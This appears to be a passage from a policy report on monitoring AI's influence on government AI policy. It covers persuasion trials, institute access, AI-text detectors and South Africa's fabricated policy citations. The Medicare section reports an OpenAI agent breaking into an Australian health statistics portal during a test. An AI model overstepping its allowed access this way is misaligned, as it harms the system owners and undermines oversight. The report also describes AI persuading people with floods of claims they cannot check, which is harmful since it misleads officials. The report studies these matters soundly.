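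The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. This is a little worrying for policy work, because a chatbot can give an official dozens of claims about a licensing scheme faster than anyone can check them.

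The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Most of the change in political views faded too. When 2,782 participants answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The short-term effect may matter more for policymaking, because an official who recommends against a rule two days after talking to a chatbot has already affected the decision, even if she changes her mind months later.

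The experiments are only indirect evidence about officials. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them, whereas an official usually asks a chatbot for help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less), and an official who works on AI policy every day would know far more than most participants.

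### Using AI and wanting to regulate it

A chatbot may be able to change people's views about AI policy without arguing for anything. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), surveyed 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three office-style tasks, and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text.

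Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to say that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from AI. Their support for publicly provided retraining rose, so they did not become less favourable to government action in general. Haslberger and colleagues emphasise the retraining result in the journal version's abstract.

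This is closer to AI policy than the persuasion experiments are, because one of the questions was about regulating AI. If the effect also occurs among officials, giving a ministry's staff chatbots could make them slightly less keen on AI rules, even if the chatbots' advice on those rules were balanced. But only 30% of the participants used ChatGPT weekly, and they answered the questions straight after the tasks. Officials who have used a chatbot every day for two years may have lost any initial enthusiasm, or become more sceptical after seeing its mistakes.

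Both experiments can provide causal evidence that documents can't. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a sufficiently large difference in their later answers is probably due to the AI. The method also works when people don't notice that their views have changed, in which case interviewing them would be useless. But the result is an average, so it can't show that a model changed a particular official's recommendation.

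### A trial with officials

AISI could run a similar experiment with civil servants. It could ask them to assess a proposal to require developers to get a licence before releasing a highly capable AI model. Everyone would read the same ten-page briefing and rate the proposal from 0 to 100. They would then work on it for 40 minutes, rate it again and write a one-page recommendation.

The officials would be in three groups:

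- The first group works from the briefing alone.
- The second group does the same but first uses a model for an unrelated task, such as rewriting an email.
- The third group also uses the model for the email, then asks it for advice on the proposal.

Suppose average support starts at 60 in every group and ends at 60 in the first, 55 in the second and 47 in the third. Using a model at all would account for about 5 points of the drop, and its advice for another 8. Without the second group, researchers would attribute all 13 points to the advice.

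The trial would need many officials. If their final ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their first ratings, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 900 per group. AISI could reduce these numbers by having each official assess several proposals. It could also include some proposals unrelated to AI, such as a change to water pricing, to help show whether any shift was specific to AI policy.

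AISI should test the product that officials use, including its standing instructions. It should also measure the model's slant on AI regulation specifically, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's position on one topic can differ from its overall position. Extra groups in the trial could use deliberately slanted models, one favouring developers and another favouring strict rules, to show how far a known slant moves officials. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, compared liberal, conservative and unbiased models in this way.

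A change of view may be justified, because the model might have pointed out a real flaw in the proposal. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests judging a model's influence against deliberative polling, in which people study balanced material and discuss it before giving their views. AISI could have a separate group of officials spend a day discussing the licensing proposal with experts who disagree about it. If their support also fell to about 47, the model's advice would look more helpful. If it rose to 65, AISI would have good reason to examine what the model had told people.

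The written recommendations might be more useful than the ratings. An official could rate licensing just as highly after talking to a model but recommend an exemption for companies with fewer than 500 employees. If 30 of the 140 officials who got the model's advice recommended that exemption, but only 4 of the 140 who worked from the briefing alone did, AISI could check the stored conversations to see whether the model had suggested it.

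It is unclear whether AISI's current mandate covers all of this. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). A test of whether a chatbot favours its own developer could easily count as research on bias. However, AISI still publishes work under the heading "Human Influence", including a June 2026 test of whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. A trial about changes in officials' views would probably fit there.

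### Access by agreement

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers and has no legal right to them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

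Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. By 12 October AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was confident that this would continue but said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

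Losing early access would matter less for a study of policymaking than for safety testing. Officials mostly use released products, which AISI can buy, and the persuasion experiments used publicly available models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bigger problem is that a developer could delay AISI's access to its next model if AISI published evidence that the developer's chatbot made officials less willing to regulate the company. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and the trouble in September seems to have come from US restrictions.

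In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research group, called for a stronger arrangement in which a regulator could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such powers would protect testing but still wouldn't give anyone access to a department's prompts.

AISI doesn't appear to have any right to obtain prompt logs from ministers or departments. With access to a model, it can ask its own questions, but it can't see what a minister asked or which answer she relied on. It would have to ask the department for the logs, and the department could refuse. The National Audit Office, by contrast, has a legal right to departments' documents.

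### Inside the Cabinet Office

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which made much of the government's AI policy. Andy Burnham's new government abolished that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that Narayan also works from the Cabinet Office. If his officials used a chatbot to prepare an AI bill, AISI would be investigating people in its own department.

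Jackson reports that Labour's promised AI bill was meant to put AISI at arm's length from ministers, which would normally have given it more control over its own work. But the bill had not appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The government also uses AISI in its diplomacy. At the United Nations in September, Burnham argued that it should have a leading role in AI regulation and safety. That gives ministers a reason to keep AISI on good terms with developers, since it would be much less useful to them if it couldn't test the latest models.

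Being inside the Cabinet Office has some advantages. An internal request for 420 civil servants to spend an afternoon on a trial would probably be more likely to succeed than the same request from a university. A department might also be more willing to share prompt logs with AISI than with outsiders if the logs stayed within government, but its consent might then depend on AISI publishing little about them.

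### The US institute

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. CAISI also tests models by agreement with their developers, and announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

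CAISI's access to American models looks more secure than AISI's, because the White House wants US authorities to see them before US allies do. But CAISI seems more exposed to changes in its own government's policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A future commerce secretary could presumably redirect it again.

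According to Axios, the agreements cover testing before release and research on models' capabilities and security. They don't obviously cover a trial of how chatbots affect officials. CAISI would also have a conflict of interest if it examined an export rule on AI chips, since its parent department, Commerce, writes those rules. That examination would fall to Commerce's inspector general, though CAISI's staff could help test the model.

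### The Medicare breach

An institute that relies on other bodies to report problems may learn of them very late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The breach was unrelated to AI influence on policy, but the government later released almost 100 pages of messages that show how the news reached Australia's AI Safety Institute. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, used the messages to reconstruct the timeline.

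| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
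| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the date in the released documents is 19 June. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI said it had spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

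The last nine days of delay happened inside the Australian government. Services Australia had not contacted the institute by 19 September, when someone from the minister's office asked about it. The agency's security chief replied that his team had focused on verifying and containing the breach. The minister's representative suggested briefing the institute the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

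News of a problem with policy advice could take even longer to reach an institute than news of a breach, because a slanted answer may look like an ordinary opinion and is harder for engineers to confirm than a security vulnerability. If a developer found that an update had made its chatbot unusually hostile to AI audits, but an institute learned of this 92 days after the update, a ministry could by then have held a 12-week consultation on audits and used the chatbot to summarise the responses.

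A legal duty to notify the institute directly would shorten the wait. If OpenAI had told Australia's institute within three days of documenting the breach, the wait would have been at most 57 days instead of 92. To shorten it further, developers would have to look for such problems more often.

Australia's government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. In October 2026 the UK government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that the plans contained no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". Even a strict reporting law might not cover slanted advice from an AI system unless it defined such advice as an incident.

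### The four tests

| Test | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Can produce its own data by experiment; no apparent right to departments' prompt logs | Early access to major US models; no apparent right to other agencies' prompt logs |
| Independence from developers | Publicly funded, but needs their goodwill for early access | Similar, though the White House's support strengthens its position |
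| Technical capacity | Excellent, including experiments on people | Experienced in testing models; persuasion is outside its stated work |
| Shared model dependence | Low when it surveys people directly | Depends on the method |

AISI's technical capacity should grow, since the government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its experiments mostly avoid shared model dependence, because the main measurement is what people say before and after a conversation. The analysis can still involve models, as when Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen out inattentive participants and an automated system to check claims. In a trial with a few hundred officials, people could do both jobs.

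AISI would need no new legal powers to run the trial with officials, as long as departments agreed to take part. Ministers might be reluctant to publish a result showing that a chatbot they had bought was making their staff less willing to regulate AI. AISI should therefore register the trial publicly before it starts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their experiments, and commit to a publication date. It could also have a university hold a copy of the anonymised data. AISI withholds most of the transcripts from the persuasion experiments, partly because they often contain personal data, but the researchers have published enough data for others to reproduce their results.

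## University teams that detect AI-written text

University researchers can look for AI-written text in published documents without anyone's agreement, whereas AISI could run its trial only if officials agreed to take part. Atkinson and O'Bryan, of Northeastern and Harvard, did this for US and Chinese government documents in a July 2026 pilot study. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) did the same for the British and Swedish parliaments in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*.

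### How a detector scores a text

Detectors look for patterns of wording that are more common in AI-written text than in human writing. Suvanto and colleagues' detector is simple enough to follow step by step. They took older parliamentary texts, had a model summarise each one, and had a model write a new text from the summary. This gave them human and AI texts on the same subjects. They then gave each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, a starting weight of

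(*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ + *c*₀)

where *c*₁ is how often it appears in the AI texts and *c*₀ is how often it appears in the human ones. A word that appears 90 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human texts starts at 0.8. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. To classify a new text, the detector adds up the weights of all its words and pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI-written if the total is zero or more. One unusual word rarely decides the result, and short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence.

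Pangram, the commercial detector that Atkinson and O'Bryan used, was also trained on paired human and AI texts, but users can't look up the weights behind a classification. It divides a document into passages, classifies each one, and scores the document from 0 to 1 by the fraction classified as AI-written. If it flags 3 of 20 equally long passages, the score is 0.15. A source with an average score of 0.10 could have one fully AI-written document in ten, or a little AI-written text in every document.

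### The pilot on US and Chinese documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from ten sources, with at most 100 per source per year. They used 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a baseline for 2024, 2025 and 2026 up to 25 April. No source averaged more than 0.01 in 2021.

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average score, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* commentary (Chinese army newspaper) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
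| Cyberspace Administration of China (internet regulator) | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| China's science ministry, work briefings | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| Commentary on Chinese government policy | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| China's State Council (cabinet), official documents | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Other Chinese ministries, official documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| *Military Review* (US Army journal) | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
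| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Federal Register (US rules and official notices) | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| White House science office, news releases | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping. A computer draws many samples from the documents, allowing repeats, and records each sample's average. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. The interval excludes zero for four of the ten sources.

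With each source weighted equally, the 2026 average was 0.07 for China (95% interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the US (0.01 to 0.11). The 13 DARPA news items therefore count as much toward the US figure as the 86 Federal Register documents, and neither DARPA's news page nor an army journal makes AI policy.

Atkinson and O'Bryan conclude that signs of AI-written text in the US are mostly in publications that result from policy work. They place the Chinese signs closer to the policy work itself, because China's internet regulator writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, but their own examples weaken this contrast.

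The regulator's stream combines eleven channels, including binding rules, news and commentary. The researchers drew two high-scoring documents from it at random, and both are commentary on policies the government had already announced. One, which scored 0.79, is an essay about China's new rules on humanlike AI services. The official documents of the State Council and the ministries scored almost zero. In both countries, then, the detector found little AI-written text in the policies themselves.

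Government websites also publish work by outsiders. A Tsinghua University professor signed one of the Chinese policy commentaries that scored 1.00, so even a correct detection of AI text in it wouldn't show that an official had used AI.

### How much the low US scores rule out

The White House science office helps make US AI policy, so its score of zero seems important. The score is less certain than its interval of 0.00 to 0.00 suggests, because the method calculates the interval by resampling the same five documents. If all five score zero, every new sample also averages zero.

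A better approach is to ask how common AI-assisted releases could be without any turning up in the sample. Suppose a share *p* of the office's releases are AI-assisted and the detector never misses one. The chance of drawing *n* releases with no AI assistance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five releases, the bound is 45%. Even if nearly half of the office's releases were AI-assisted, a sample of five could plausibly contain none of them.

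Pangram gave a score of 0.51 to one of the 86 Federal Register documents, an April 2026 notice about moving the office of the health department's chief information officer. With one flagged document, the upper bound is 5.4%, compared with 3.4% if Pangram had flagged nothing. At least one other document probably had some flagged text. If only one had scored above zero, about 37% of the bootstrap samples would have left it out and averaged zero, so the paper's 65% interval would have started at zero, but it starts at 0.01. With two flagged documents, the bound is 7.1%.

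These bounds also assume a perfect detector. If Pangram detected only 70% of AI-assisted documents, the bounds would rise to about 64% for the White House releases and 10% for the Federal Register.

The Federal Register sample isn't really a sample of AI policy either. Atkinson and O'Bryan searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and the results include a rule on haze in Colorado. They also cut each document off at 50,000 characters, which shortened 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents. A rule's binding text normally comes after a long preamble, so in the longest rules the detector may not have analyzed any of it.

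A monitor would need 59 documents with none flagged to lower the upper bound to 5%. The White House science office would take nearly four years to publish that many releases at its early 2026 rate. The monitor could reach 59 sooner by adding executive orders and memos on AI from elsewhere in the White House, but the result would then describe several offices together.

### Independent tests of Pangram

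Pangram partly funded the pilot, so tests by other researchers matter. The company claimed 99% accuracy in its own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).

Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), version 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the research abstracts from 2013–15. A smaller test in *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found no errors in 200 human and 200 AI texts, but by the formula above, the true error rate for either kind could still be as high as 1.5%.

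Text that is only partly AI-written is harder to identify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's "AI" label was rarely wrong, but that false alarms were much more common when its "mixed" label also counted as AI use. A score near 1 is therefore probably better evidence of AI use in a government document than a score of 0.2.

How much AI writing Pangram misses depends heavily on the text:

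| Text | Share that Pangram missed |
|---|---|
| Fully AI-written documents (version 4.1) | 3.3% |
| AI-written versions of research abstracts | 13.5–19.4% |
| Non-English AI text (version 4) | 29.2% |
| The same kind of abstracts after "humanizing" | Over 96% |

The figure for fully AI-written documents comes from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Based on earlier evaluations, Atkinson and O'Bryan describe Pangram as robust to "humanizing", which means rewriting AI text to make it look human, but the abstracts suggest that this depends on how the text is rewritten. An office could probably hide its use of AI. Most officials presumably don't bother now, but they might if a monitor started publishing scores for their office.

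The non-English result matters for the comparison with China, though it isn't specific to Chinese, and Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge there is little independent evidence on how well Pangram handles Chinese. If Pangram missed 29% of Chinese AI text, correcting for that would raise the internet regulator's average from 0.13 to about 0.18. The gap between the two countries could then be larger than the pilot suggests, but the gap is hard to interpret anyway because the two countries' samples contain different kinds of documents.

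### AI wording and AI ideas

Even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote the words, while a monitor of AI influence would be more interested in where the ideas came from. *Frontier models need only one text* includes documents in which the ideas came from AI but a human wrote the prose. Pangram, which was built to detect AI-written text, correctly classified the prose as human 96% of the time.

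Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag text that a person wrote and AI only polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited.

A detector would therefore probably miss a revenue threshold that an official took from a chatbot and put in her own words. It would probably also flag a rule that she worked out herself if she had asked a chatbot to tidy the wording.

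A rising score shows only that officials are using AI more often to write. AI's influence on their decisions may well rise too, since an official who drafts with a chatbot can easily ask it for advice.

### Written texts from two parliaments

Suvanto and colleagues applied their detector to 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament, mostly by government ministers, and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They classified each text as a whole, then classified its paragraphs separately and counted texts with at least one flagged paragraph. The earliest period in each country predates ChatGPT, so any flags in that period are almost certainly false alarms.

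| Texts | Period | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements | 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| UK statements | January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 session | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26 session, to 13 April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The increases are far too large for the initial false-alarm rates to explain. The Swedish rise is also steady from year to year. In the UK, whole-text detections stayed below 0.3% until 2025 and then jumped, but the 2026 figure of 2.1% covers only four months. Parliament published about 790 statements a year over the study period, so that figure probably represents only five or six texts. The paragraph figures are stronger evidence of an increase because they involve more texts.

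Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reported that 243 of about 4,200 UK texts contained AI-assisted content. If the 2021 false-alarm rate applied to the whole period, about 95 of those 243 would be mistakes. The paper also compares each year with the baseline, which is more informative than the total. Suvanto and colleagues found that a stricter threshold could reduce false alarms to nearly zero and still classify about 90% of the UK texts.

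They also searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and checked the matches by hand. None of the texts disclosed that AI had helped to write it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, recommends labelling documents written with AI's help, but its guidelines aren't binding.

The training examples for Suvanto and colleagues' detector came only from Gemini and GPT models, and only from Gemini for Swedish, so it may be worse at recognising text from Claude or other models. A future version could fix this. The study also covers statements on every subject, not just AI. If 3% of UK statements concerned AI, there would be about 24 a year, and at the 2026 rate the detector would flag about four of them. A researcher could read four statements closely, but couldn't infer much from a rise to six the next year.

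### Speeches and consultation responses

Suvanto and colleagues left out speeches because transcripts can keep traces of spontaneous speech, which are hard to imitate in AI-written training examples. No study appears to have measured AI use in real parliamentary speeches with a tested detector, and the available evidence comes from journalists counting phrases.

PoliticsHome found that UK MPs and peers said "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same period of 2024 and 227 in 2023. A Labour MP had told the site that ChatGPT often opens speeches this way. However, 2024 is a poor comparison because a general election interrupted that year's sittings and brought in many new MPs. The phrase is also almost 200 years old, according to Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*. Members may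 copy it from each other, and anyone who wants to avoid suspicion can drop it.

A university team could do better by training a detector on speeches from before 2022 and AI-written speeches on the same subjects. The team would need to test the detector separately on prepared speeches and improvised remarks. It could also leave out routine openings so that the result didn't depend on one fashionable phrase.

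There also seem to be no studies that detect AI-written text in consultation responses, although the risk isn't new. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that many US agencies assumed public comments were genuine and didn't follow up on them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes flagging near-identical AI-written comments from one organisation, which would help agencies spot a campaign but wouldn't show how many individuals had used a chatbot.

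Canada's consultation would be a good place to start, because ISED has published the responses. They average fewer than six answers per respondent, and many answers are probably too short to classify alone. If the published data allow it, a team could combine each person's answers before running the detector. The team could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same detector on responses to a Canadian consultation from before ChatGPT. It should publish only totals, since many people have good reasons to use AI to write and a false accusation could discourage them from responding again.

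### Stanford's AI Index

The pilot was a single study. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is in its ninth edition. Its chapter *Policy and Governance* (2026) already tracks measures of AI policymaking such as national AI strategies, laws, public spending and witnesses at hearings. For 2025 it records 150 AI-related laws in US states, 58 AI-related federal regulations and 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. The chapter doesn't track whether AI helped write any of the laws or regulations.

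The Index could add such an indicator fairly easily, because its staff already find the documents, which is a large part of the work. They could run a detector on the 150 state laws and 58 federal regulations each year. If it flagged none, the upper bounds would be about 2% for the laws and 5% for the regulations, assuming again that the detector missed nothing.

The staff would first need to test the detector on laws from before ChatGPT, as the Legislative Counsel would with its drafts. They would need to include laws on other subjects, because the states together passed fewer than ten AI-related laws in 2020. The list of state laws also omits laws whose final text doesn't contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", even if they regulate deepfakes.

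Some researchers at Stanford could help track AI's influence on AI policy. They used documented cases of AI hallucination to calibrate detectors, then tracked AI-written text in four US state courts, as Stanford HAI (2026) described in November. Court filings are closer to legislation than web pages or admissions essays are.

The Index's independence from AI developers is less convincing. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary by an outside firm, lists Google and OpenAI among the 2026 edition's supporting partners, along with the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid and Infosys. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the Index an independent initiative and lists Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google among the members of its steering committee. There is no evidence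 that these ties have affected the Index's figures.

The conflict would be mild for a simple count of AI-written text, because the count wouldn't favour one developer over another. It would be more serious if the Index tried to identify which company's model had written each document. Atkinson and O'Bryan consider this the most important technical improvement, since it would help show how much a government relies on one supplier. The Index would find it awkward to publish that one supporter's model had written most of a government's AI policy documents, but if it never looked, outsiders might wonder why.

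### The four tests

| Test | University detection team | AI Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Excellent for published documents; none to drafts or prompt logs | The same, and it already collects AI laws and regulations |
| Independence from developers | Depends on each team's funding | Weaker, given its reported supporters and steering committee |
| Technical capacity | Strong on detection; needs legal experts to interpret the results | Strong on annual data; would need help with detection |
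| Shared model dependence | Low for detection itself | Low if it uses a separate detector |

Using a detector avoids most of the problem of shared slants, but researchers may still use chatbots for other parts of the work. Atkinson and O'Bryan had Claude check a sample of 200 documents for collection errors, and it wrongly flagged two DARPA documents as suspicious because they mentioned the US "Department of War". The mistake was harmless because the researchers reviewed the flags. But if a team used a chatbot to decide which documents counted as AI policy, the chatbot's errors could affect every later result.

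Several teams could also depend on the same company, Pangram. It charges by the word, so the web study tested only a sample of its pages. Pangram also updates its detector. If a monitor used version 4 one year and version 4.1 the next, a change in the detector could look like a change in the government's writing. The monitor should keep all its documents and rerun the old ones with each new version. It could also run an open detector, such as Suvanto and colleagues', alongside Pangram, because it could keep that one fixed.

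Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating their analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules registered in advance. For AI policy, quarterly or yearly figures would probably be better because there are so few documents. They also recommend treating a high score as a reason to look more closely, not as a finding about a particular document. A university team cannot demand the drafts behind a suspicious rule, but it could pass the rule to someone who knows how to request them.

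## Journalists and campaign groups using public records

Journalists and campaign groups made their most consequential finding about AI in AI policy in a reference list that anyone could read. The list, in South Africa's draft national AI policy, included sources that didn't exist, and Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft because of them in April 2026. Journalists and campaign groups also often know how to obtain documents that a government hasn't published.

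### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March, and the government published it on 10 April with two months for public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft was 86 pages long and had 67 references, at least six of them fabricated.

In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle, of the campaign group Article One, writes that he had asked Malatsi for a longer comment period, then heard that one of the journals in the reference list didn't exist. He checked the list, found six sources that seemed invented, and told Malatsi on 24 April.

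The news site News24 published its own findings the next day. TechCentral's *Withdraw AI policy, Malatsi told, as fake citations row grows* reports that the editors of three journals confirmed to News24 that their journals never published the articles credited to them. The editors' confirmation is better evidence than a failed web search, since a real article in a small journal can be hard to find online.

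Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The department suspended two officials on 30 April (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed. She said that suspension wasn't a finding of guilt and that the department intended to finish its investigation within 60 days (Moonstone, *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*). A notice in the Government Gazette made the withdrawal official on 12 June (ITWeb, 2026, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*).

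Malatsi also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the draft, though the department will still write the new version. Their tasks include recommending real sources to replace the fictitious ones, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*. This could make the policy look better supported than it is, if a real article is cited for an unchanged paragraph that was written without it. The panel must also assess whether the evidence for each position is adequate, which should reduce that risk.

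The department had planned to publish the revised draft in January 2027. By the end of October 2026, an official was saying the public wouldn't see it before March (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

### What the fabricated references prove

The six references are strong evidence that somebody used AI, and they show that a model's errors got into the draft. They are much weaker evidence of where the policy's ideas came from. ChatGPT might have written whole paragraphs with references attached, or an official might have written the policy and then asked ChatGPT to fill out the bibliography.

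The department has offered another explanation. Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that officials had translated a document from Chile into English as background material, and that the references came from it. The committee's chair asked whether fictitious references in the policy had therefore come from the Chilean document, but Jordan-Dyani wouldn't confirm it.

The titles make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) lists all six, and every one mentions South Africa, as in "AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI". A Chilean document is unlikely to have cited six articles about South Africa. ChatGPT could have invented South African versions while translating or editing the document, but confirming that would require the prompt logs.

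A similar case came to light within days. News24 found over 100 fake references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on immigration, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026). Home Affairs said that someone seemed to have added the references afterwards, and that the body of the paper didn't cite them. The department has an interest in saying this, but journalists could check it against dated drafts. If the list first appeared in a late draft while the text above it stayed the same, the department's account would be fairly convincing.

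For the AI policy, a monitor would want to trace where the proposals themselves came from. The draft would have created seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and an AI Insurance Superfund. Prompt logs and dated drafts could show whether the superfund came from ChatGPT. McCrindle has also asked for the 32 submissions on an earlier policy framework from 2024, including those from Microsoft and Huawei. If one of those submissions proposed such a fund, the officials could have got the idea from it.

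ChatGPT probably changed the outcome in one respect, by delaying the policy. The second draft will come at least 11 months after the first, and the department is using the time to reconsider the seven proposed institutions. An official involved in the redraft said in July that the original principles and vision remained intact, according to TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. If the new draft drops the superfund, the fake references may have contributed indirectly. However, critics had attacked the proposed institutions before anyone noticed the references, so the consultation alone might have had the same result.

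### The checks that missed them

The draft went through the department's internal review, several reviews by the minister and a Cabinet decision, and none of them caught the problem. Malatsi told MPs that he hadn't verified each reference and that the department had no system for detecting undeclared AI use, ITWeb reported. The department began its internal checks on the references only after News24's story.

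Six of the 67 references were fabricated, so someone who looked up 20 at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that would have taken less than two hours. Looking up only ten would have given a 64% chance.

Jordan-Dyani said the department would introduce disclosure rules and stronger verification. Checking references is worthwhile, but it would not reveal whether a chatbot had suggested the superfund.

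### Ministers' questions to chatbots

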